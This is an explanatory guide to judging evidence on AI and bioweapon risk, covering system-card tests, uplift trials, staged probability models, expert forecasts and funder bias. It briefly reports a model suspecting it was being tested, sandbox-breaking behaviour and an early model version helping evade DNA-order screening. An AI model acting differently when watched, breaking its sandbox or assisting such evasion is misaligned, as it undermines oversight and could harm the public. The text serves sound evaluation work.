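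Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision to add the protections was largely justified, even though they found the evidence of danger weak. These views are compatible, because taking a precaution requires less evidence than concluding that the danger is real. The decision is still slight evidence of danger, since Anthropic would have been less likely to make it if its tests had been reassuring.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its cards now give an overall judgement of risk, with less emphasis on ruling in and ruling out. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapon at "very low but not negligible". That judgement accounts for the company's safeguards, so it does not mean that the model itself could offer very little help.

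### Reading one card closely

The Mythos Preview card is good for practice because Anthropic gives a pass mark for each of its main biological tests. A reader should start with the two thresholds that the tests are meant to inform. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can significantly help expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about the lower threshold and applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one.

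The table compares the main biological results with the marks that Anthropic considered notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen experts question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | A median of 2 (lower threshold), or a third of experts giving 4 (higher threshold) | Median of 2, and nobody gave 4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | 57.4% |
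| Two long virology tasks that the model does alone | More than 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Biologists write a virology protocol with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 4.3 |
| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario with the model | One credible plan that owes much to the model | None |
| The model designs genetic sequences, in competition with 57 specialists | The 75th percentile, then the best specialist | Above the 75th percentile, below the best |

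As with pre-registration, a pass mark means more if the developer chose it before seeing any results. Anthropic does not state when it set these marks. Some are also less informative than they look. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3% on the virology test, more than twice the mark, so another pass was almost certain. On one of the long tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81. The models scored on opposite sides of the mark, but a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise.

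The baseline used to measure uplift also needs checking. Anthropic compares against the tools people had in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This shows how far AI has come since then, but it will usually overstate the marginal risk of releasing one more model in 2026, when an attacker could use a rival's model instead.

A reader should then find out which version of the model the developer tested. Anthropic removed the safeguards from the version it gave to experts and biologists, and for the automated tests it reported the highest score from several versions. Both are sensible ways to test the worst case, but neither shows what an ordinary user would get.

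Anthropic left out tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and a set of short computing tasks because it had come to doubt their scoring. It explains these choices, and they are reasonable, but when a developer drops the tests its models pass most easily, readers can't compare the number of passes in one system card with the number in the next.

### The experts who wrote protocols

In the protocol trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, to write complete instructions for a difficult, published virology procedure. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Everyone had up to 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

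Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than the internet group's, though the text does not give that group's average. Even the best protocol had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written.

The trial is small, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether it assigned the models at random or whether the graders knew who had used which model. In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people later made with the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three. If luck or scheduling can shift the average by a full error, the improvement of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

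Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without human help, and these averaged 4.0 critical errors. So on this task, biologists using the model did no better than the model alone. The model may have most of the relevant knowledge, or the biologists may have trusted it too much to correct it. Experts in the card's other exercises complained that the model was overconfident and elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them, which is some support for the second explanation.

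The scenario trial is weaker evidence because all ten participants had Mythos Preview and could be compared only with users of earlier models. The graders thought their results were similar to those of the earlier users.

Amazon ran a much larger trial on one of its own models before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 139 people with a little biology training wrote plans for a biological attack, with or without the model. The graders did not know which plans had a model's help. The researchers had decided in advance to count the help as material uplift only if the model raised at least one score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

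No biological score met that standard, which required two significant results at once. A parallel test on radiological weapons did meet it, which shows that the method could produce a warning. But the standard is strict, so moderate help from the model could have gone uncounted. The graders rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the feasibility scores are predictions.

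### The cards of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. Yet Rosalind scored 78.3% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, while Astra scored 63.3%.

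The gap comes from refusals. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. Dividing each score by the share of questions that the model was willing to answer gives a rough idea of what it knows:

GPT-6 Astra: 63.3 / 70.8 ≈ 89%

GPT-Rosalind-6: 78.3 / 90.6 ≈ 86%

This estimate puts the two models at about the same level of knowledge, as it should. Someone who compared only the raw scores would have mistaken Astra's reluctance to answer for a lack of knowledge.

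OpenAI makes its own correction by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives Rosalind 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. This is cautious, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests. Infobae reports that, after the correction, Rosalind passed the threshold on three of the four tests that had one, and that OpenAI kept the model in its "high" risk category, one level below the top.

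On the same day, OpenAI corrected an older card. It lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one of SecureBio's tests from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had searched the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not. The change is small, but it is a reason to check the date of the version a writer cites.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its card includes new tests that OpenAI calls exploratory, and Turner quotes the card's descriptions of them. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet published. Using unpublished results is a good way to prevent a model from answering from memory, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could change the score considerably.

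SecureBio tested the model independently before its release and had four days to produce preliminary findings. With the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI fixed this weakness in the second line of defence before release, supplying an updated version that refused every request. No version with full safeguards ever helped with these requests. SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's abilities and no clear leap.

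In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new types of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes another exercise with experts. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, believed they could not have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimated time savings are opinions, because nobody attempted the work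 without the model.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but said Anthropic should make clear what number would have counted as crossing it. This is a good objection, because an exercise may inform a judgement but tests it only if some result would have changed the verdict.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A low score or a refusal is weaker evidence of safety when the model suspects it is being tested.

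Safeguards can change after release too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes an ongoing effort to test models already on the market by repeatedly sending them the same 542 biology questions, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models behaved consistently over the month to early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A system card describes the safeguards on the day of release, so it may no longer match the model's behavior months later.

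### What a reporting standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers should report biological and chemical benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

- the threat that a test is relevant to, and the scores that would rule it in or out
- how the authors built and graded the test
- which version of the model took it, and with what help
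- the scores and their uncertainty
- how people or other models did on the same test
- what the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind

Under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a model report (their term for a system card) gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in another paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could report a bad test perfectly, and a high score would not mean that the model was safe.

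Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to three cards from spring 2025. For its best-reported test, OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The counts were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and five of 19 for Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google left out human experts' scores, so readers could see that Gemini had improved but not whether it was good. Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards. No card included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

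These companies were among the most open, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is. The scoring also involved judgement, although Reed and colleagues discussed their disagreements and gave the companies a chance to object.

Cards have improved since then, but unevenly. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists a virology test with several correct answers per question, the harder format that SecureBio recommends. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card gives pass marks, expert baselines and the state of the safeguards, but no sample questions. It refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its automated tests, and such references would earn no credit under the standard. It also does not explain how many notable results, or which combination, would have put the model over the higher threshold.

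## Checking how a capability becomes a probability of attack

A system card can show that a model helped biologists write better protocols, and a laboratory trial can show how many novices finished a task, but neither result is a probability of attack. To estimate one, an author has to make assumptions about how many people would try, what else would stop them and how much harm they would do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, calls for a sound *threat model* (an account of who would attack and how) and a way to test it. If a report goes straight from a test score to a warning, its author has probably made these assumptions without stating them.

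### Multiplying the stages

The usual method is to divide an attack into stages and estimate the chance that someone who reaches each stage will pass it. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 0.2 chance of working out what to do, 0.1 of managing the laboratory work, 0.05 of avoiding detection and 0.3 of releasing the product effectively. AI then raises the first chance to 0.8 and changes nothing else.

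without AI: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0003

with AI: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0012

Out of 10,000 attempts, three would succeed without AI and 12 with it.

AI can raise the risk of an attack substantially even if knowledge is only a small part of the difficulty, because the chances of succeeding at each step multiply. In the example, the laboratory work and avoiding detection are both harder than working out what to do, and AI helps with neither, yet the risk quadruples. Sceptics sometimes argue that AI hardly matters because knowledge is such a small part of the difficulty, but that is true only when difficulties add up, as time and effort do. If a project takes 100 weeks and an attacker spends five of them looking things up, a chatbot that makes this instant shortens the project by 5%.

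The size of the effect depends on how often people fail at the stage where AI helps. If the chance of success at that stage is 0.2 without AI, AI can multiply the risk by at most five, and if it is 0.9, by at most 1.11. A sceptic has a good argument if they can show that nearly every would-be attacker already finds the necessary information. Showing that the laboratory work is harder isn't enough, unless it is so hard that practically nobody succeeds, in which case better information changes nothing. 1a3orn's blocker principle calls for this calculation.

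Readers can't judge how much a fourfold increase in the chance of success matters without knowing the number of attempts. With one attempt every ten years, the example implies a successful attack about every 33,000 years without AI and every 8,300 years with it. With 100 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.03 a year without AI to 0.12 with it, or about one every eight years.

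### Righetti's estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains one of the few full calculations of this kind. It covers only attacks in which "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and diseases that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

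He then imagined a future AI that, in a controlled trial, enables an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps such people write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The arrows in the table show what he changed for this scenario.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
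|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
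| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range around its central value. The yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.15% without the AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

A reader can check this roughly by multiplying the central values for each group and adding the groups together. This gives 0.17% without the AI and 1.4% with it, reasonably close to the published figures. The check also shows that Righetti's summary mislabels the third row. The summary describes it as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as the share who get through. Taking the label literally would still give 0.17% without the AI, but 2.4% with it.

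Adding the changes one at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change added | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.57% |
| Science graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.02% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises to 1% | 1.26% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises to 40% | 1.38% |

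The imagined laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which roughly triples the risk. The other changes bring the total increase to eightfold. They are plausible, since an AI that helps graduates may help other people too, and better odds could tempt more people to try. The planning test does not affect the numbers, because Righetti assumes that the AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

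Other choices probably make the estimate too low. The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, and the toll was far higher in a minority of simulations. If the results follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values and fits Righetti's ranges, the averages are about four times the medians. Righetti also regards his figure as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such an AI, because it covers only one type of attacker.

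The 1% applies only to an AI that passes both tests and has no added safeguards. The chatbots in Active Site's 2025 trial did not produce a significant gain, and the best plan in RAND's experiment scored 5.24. Newer models may do better, but anyone who quotes 1% as today's risk needs evidence that today's models pass.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave their own numbers. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% a year without the AI to 0.6% with it. This is useful support, but they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards his. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole 90% range was above another's. One reviewer did not expect an AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people thought.

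### Which inputs drive the answer

Doubling an input that applies to everyone doubles the risk, so the inputs with the widest ranges matter most. Righetti's range for the chance that an attack causes an epidemic is 10% to 40%, a factor of four. The range for the number of biology PhDs who would try an attack is 0.03 to 3 per million each year, a factor of 100.

No one has direct data on how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one, and also compared the problem with attempts to assassinate US presidents. Public records may miss most plots. They list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate.

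The next table varies only the number of biology PhDs who would try, within his own range.

| Biology PhDs who would try, per million a year | Without the AI | With the AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 3 times |

If few trained biologists want to attack, nearly all the risk comes from people who need the AI, so the AI multiplies the risk many times. If more trained biologists want to attack, the risk is already high without the AI, so the AI multiplies it less, although it adds more in absolute terms. An alarmed writer could cite the 18-fold increase and a sceptic the 3-fold increase, and no laboratory trial could show which was right. A report should therefore give the risk with and without AI, as well as the ratio between them.

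### Can AI replace practical experience?

The main dispute about laboratory success is over tacit knowledge. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that expertise and organisation are major obstacles to weapons programmes. Righetti cites her example of a worker who needs a feel for how hard to press when crushing cells. He also cites an estimate from her book that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons, which suggests scientific knowledge alone was far from enough. But this spending is weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who, unlike a military programme, would not need large quantities of stable weapons.

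Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison, though still much larger than a lone wolf. The cult was determined and spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, but it lacked practical skill. It failed several times to produce biological agents before it turned to the nerve agent sarin. According to Righetti, contaminated equipment may explain one of these failures, and the cult's attempts to spray a biological agent also failed.

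The same case can support the opposite conclusion, because a good adviser might have recognised the contamination. Righetti lists other replies to the historical argument. Many of the case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and kits and instructional videos have since made laboratory work easier. AI models also do well on questions that virologists expected only people with hands-on experience to answer. Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they can't remember so many scattered facts without years of experience. A language model can store those facts, so it may be able to explain what an experienced scientist knows only by intuition.

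"Tacit knowledge" covers several abilities, and AI probably helps with some more than others. Working out why an experiment failed depends partly on knowledge, which a chatbot can put into words. Developing steady hands takes practice, although a future AI could correct mistakes by watching live video. Some experts Righetti interviewed pointed out that new students need months to carry out protocols even with supervision, while others stressed that some people learn much faster.

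Active Site's trial doesn't fully support either side. Many novices without a chatbot learned to keep cells alive, but the chatbots gave bad advice on the DNA puzzle, which showed that they were not yet reliable for coaching.

Time may matter as much as skill. Righetti estimates that, of the people who put at least a month into such a project, 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year. By this estimate, an AI that halved the time needed would double the number of people who persist long enough to finish, while one that saved 5% would barely change it. In the survey he used, science graduates' chance of success came mostly from those who would persist for at least a year. To have a large effect, AI would therefore have to make novices competent within three to six months. Active Site's trial gave participants eight weeks, so it could not show whether chatbots help people who persist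 for longer.

### Reading expert forecasts

Where data are lacking, authors often turn to expert forecasts. Before relying on one, a reader should check which experts answered, exactly what they were asked, how much they disagreed and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

The claim that AI could raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the institute's summary, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance assuming that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The summary refers to "human-caused" epidemics, not attacks, so a laboratory accident could count.

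Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts do not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now, however. Later in 2025, Parry and colleagues' panel gave a median answer of 0.3% to a similar question, before learning the result of Active Site's trial. The comparison is rough because the panels were different, but people who imagine a sudden advance in AI may give a higher number than people who have already seen it happen.

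The experts' answers were also inconsistent. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI scored highly on a written test, even though the first development would be far more dangerous. This suggests that the experts were expressing general concern about advanced AI more than estimating the effect of each ability.

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. Righetti reports that the survey's estimates of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude. He used the same survey for several of his inputs, so his report and the institute's study are not fully independent evidence.

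Forecasters have erred in both directions. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the virology test, but most of those Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated how much chatbots would help in the laboratory. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's actual result, but forecasters can practise predicting trial results more easily than they can practise predicting pandemics.

Another of the panel's forecasts agrees well with Righetti's model. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey would expect the chance of an outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In the model, multiplying only the science graduates' laboratory success by five raises the risk by a factor of about 1.9. The increase is much less than fivefold because biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without the AI.

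A 2026 survey produced much higher numbers. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the specialists saw a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk, and a more than 20% chance without those efforts.

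These numbers are not forecasts of bioterrorism, because the category includes other weapons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the panel as AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. It gives the definition of a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from a US government agency, $100 billion equals about 11,400 deaths, so the financial threshold is far lower than the threshold of a million deaths.

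The panel also gave 18 of its 24 risks at least about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if AI companies and governments continued as they were. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But they surely overlap, since one event could fall into several categories, so it would be wrong to add the percentages or treat each one as a separate danger. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers collected judgements over several rounds to find areas of agreement, so the final answers are less independent than 272 separate opinions would be.

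Small changes to a question can greatly change the answer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The 50-death threshold is a two-thousandth of the 100,000 deaths in the institute's epidemic question, though a headline could call either event a major disaster. By contrast, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks were less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

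### What happened after earlier warnings

Forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction predate chatbots. In a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, according to Righetti. In 2008 a US congressional commission warned that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

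No mass biological attack followed. A study that Righetti cites counted nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, including the five from the anthrax letters. But these forecasts are hard to judge as right or wrong. Lugar's question covered four kinds of weapon, so a small chemical attack might have counted. The commission's warning depended on what governments did, and its defenders can say that governments acted.

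Even if a predicted event clearly failed to happen, that would be only modest evidence that the prediction was exaggerated. An event with a true probability of 50% fails to happen half the time, while one with a true probability of 5% fails to happen 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower probability is therefore 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9.

The smaller probabilities in today's forecasts are even harder to check. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is about 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.13, which is far too weak to prove that the 1.5% forecast was alarmist.

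## Weighing the source's interests and the evidence it withholds

Anyone can redo Righetti's multiplication, so it matters little who employs him. But readers have only Esvelt's word for what is in the chatbot answers he judged too dangerous to share. A source's motive should affect how far readers trust the parts of a report that outsiders can't inspect, though having a motive doesn't make a claim false.

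### Who gains from which answer

Every group that publishes on AI and biological weapons has something at stake, and most have reasons to lean both ways.

| Group | Reasons to raise the alarm | Reasons to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety funders and the groups they support | A large danger justifies their work and attracts donors | False alarms damage their credibility |
| Developers of closed models | Limits on open-weight models would hurt competitors, and a warning advertises how capable a product is | Warnings invite regulation and can delay a release |
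| Developers of open-weight models | Few, beyond a reputation for candour | New rules could stop them releasing weights at all |
| Biosecurity firms and testers | Worried clients buy more tests | Clients may prefer a tester who brings good news |
| Governments | Voters blame officials for attacks they failed to prevent | Officials want their country's AI industry to grow |
| Academic biologists | Fear of an attack brings money for defensive research | New rules could slow their work |

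Testers often depend on the companies they test. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, which Casagrande managed, to test its chatbot Claude. Casagrande told her that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought". Two university specialists were more sceptical. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that each stage of a weapons project needs different, highly trained experts, and Michael Montague of Johns Hopkins doubted that anyone could predict how a new pathogen would behave in a population.

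Casagrande had a paying client, but he had also seen what the chatbot could do. A reader who ignored everyone with ties to an AI company would miss the views of most people who have seen its unpublished tests. Sceptics can also have a stake, since a scholar who has spent years showing that weapons are hard to make has a reputation to protect.

Politicians have their own reasons to warn of danger. Matsakis recalls that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" two days after the White House issued an executive order on AI. Her speech shows what the administration wanted people to worry about, but it is not independent evidence of the danger.

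### The Open Philanthropy grants

The best-known accusation about money in this field is in *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 audit of a policy paper's citations. 1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of the work in the citation trail, and accused it of paying for research that would give the same answer whatever the truth was. Open Philanthropy advises donors and has worked most closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and said it had directed more than $4 billion in grants by then (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

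Open Philanthropy lists $1,420,937 in grant funding over three years for SecureBio, where two of the classroom exercise's authors worked. Open Philanthropy's *Helena — Health Security Policy* confirms the $500,000 grant to the think tank behind Helena Biosecurity.

1a3orn's figure of at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety was too low. The centre received $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*), $4,025,729 in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*) and $1,866,559 in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). This correction raises the total of the amounts in 1a3orn's post from about $11 million to about $18 million.

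The funding has continued. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the policy paper, received another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. SecureBio received $4 million in November 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024).

It helps to check what each grant was for. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) lists $37,000 for measuring how a group of experts does on the Virology Capabilities Test, and $18,550 for a website that tracks AI models' scores. Another $3,430,000 went to a programme to detect signs of new pandemics. The grants expressly for testing AI were much smaller, although SecureBio could also spend its general support on such tests.

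1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and paid for experiments that happened to lack a control group. Or it might have wanted research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn acknowledged that the truth could be somewhere in between.

Someone who had worked for 18 months at another organisation with Open Philanthropy money replied that they could think of only one project the funder had asked for. They also pointed out that the researcher who argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded. They thought the pattern had more to do with what interests people in AI safety than with instructions from a funder.

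That reply is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy ordered particular results, but a weaker answer to the charge of bias, because a funder can influence a field just by choosing whom to support. The funder's biosecurity team wrote in a 2026 announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, that AI "could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons". People who share that concern are more likely to apply, and probably more likely to get a grant. Even if they are all honest, as a group they may ask more questions that could reveal a danger than questions that could rule one out.

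The pattern of grants fits both of 1a3orn's explanations about equally well, so we can't use it to tell which is right. A better test is whether the funder also pays for work that could weaken its case. The $37,000 grant is a small example because it paid for a comparison between AI models and a group of experts. A group should outscore a single virologist, so this comparison made it harder for the models to look impressive.

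### How much to discount a biased source

The likelihood ratio shows how much a source's leanings should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a new chatbot gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. An organisation then announces a test result but publishes no details. The table uses invented probabilities for three kinds of organisation.

| Source and announcement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
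|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, alarming | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 77% |
| Neutral, reassuring | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 9% |
| Inclined to alarm, alarming | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 37% |
| Inclined to alarm, reassuring | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Inclined to reassure, alarming | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% |
| Inclined to reassure, reassuring | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 23% |

For an alarm from the source inclined to alarm, the calculation is:

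new odds = 3/7 × 0.95/0.70 ≈ 0.58, or a belief of about 37%

The reader learns little from this alarm because the source would probably have raised it anyway. With these numbers, the source raises the alarm about 78% of the time, although the claim has only a 30% chance of being true. When it reports good news, the reader's belief in the claim drops to 7%, slightly lower than after the same news from a neutral source. Lawyers and historians likewise give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

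The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If an open-weight developer that usually plays down the danger reported that its own model had helped novices, that would be stronger evidence than the same report from a campaign group.

Readers can misuse this method by choosing numbers that suit them. Someone who decides that a safety group would issue a warning with a probability of 0.95 whether or not the claim is true has set the likelihood ratio to 1, so no warning from that group can change their mind. The group's record is a better basis for these numbers. If three of its ten published results disappointed its supporters, the reader has some reason to think that it reports what it finds.

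The discount also applies only to what readers must take on trust. If the organisation publishes its design, data and code, readers can work out the probabilities from the experiment, and the organisation's motives matter much less.

### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied this problem far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI safety. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry money. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. This difference is a good reason to discount sponsored research somewhat, but not to ignore it.

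The sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on *blinding* (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). So the bias probably comes in elsewhere, such as in what a sponsor chooses to compare its drug with, though companies may also get better results because they test drugs that are more likely to work. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies. In research on AI, the choices equivalent to a drug trial's comparison are the baseline, the task and the type of user, and a reader should check whether someone with no stake in the answer would naturally have made the same ones.

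*Selective publication* means publishing some results and withholding others. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared published trials with the records that companies had to file with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative or unclear, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

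Selective publication can mislead readers even if every study is honest. In the earlier example, one alarm from a neutral source raised belief from 30% to 77%. Now suppose the source runs five independent tests and announces only the alarming ones.

chance of at least one alarm if the claim is true: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.00

chance of at least one alarm if it is false: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

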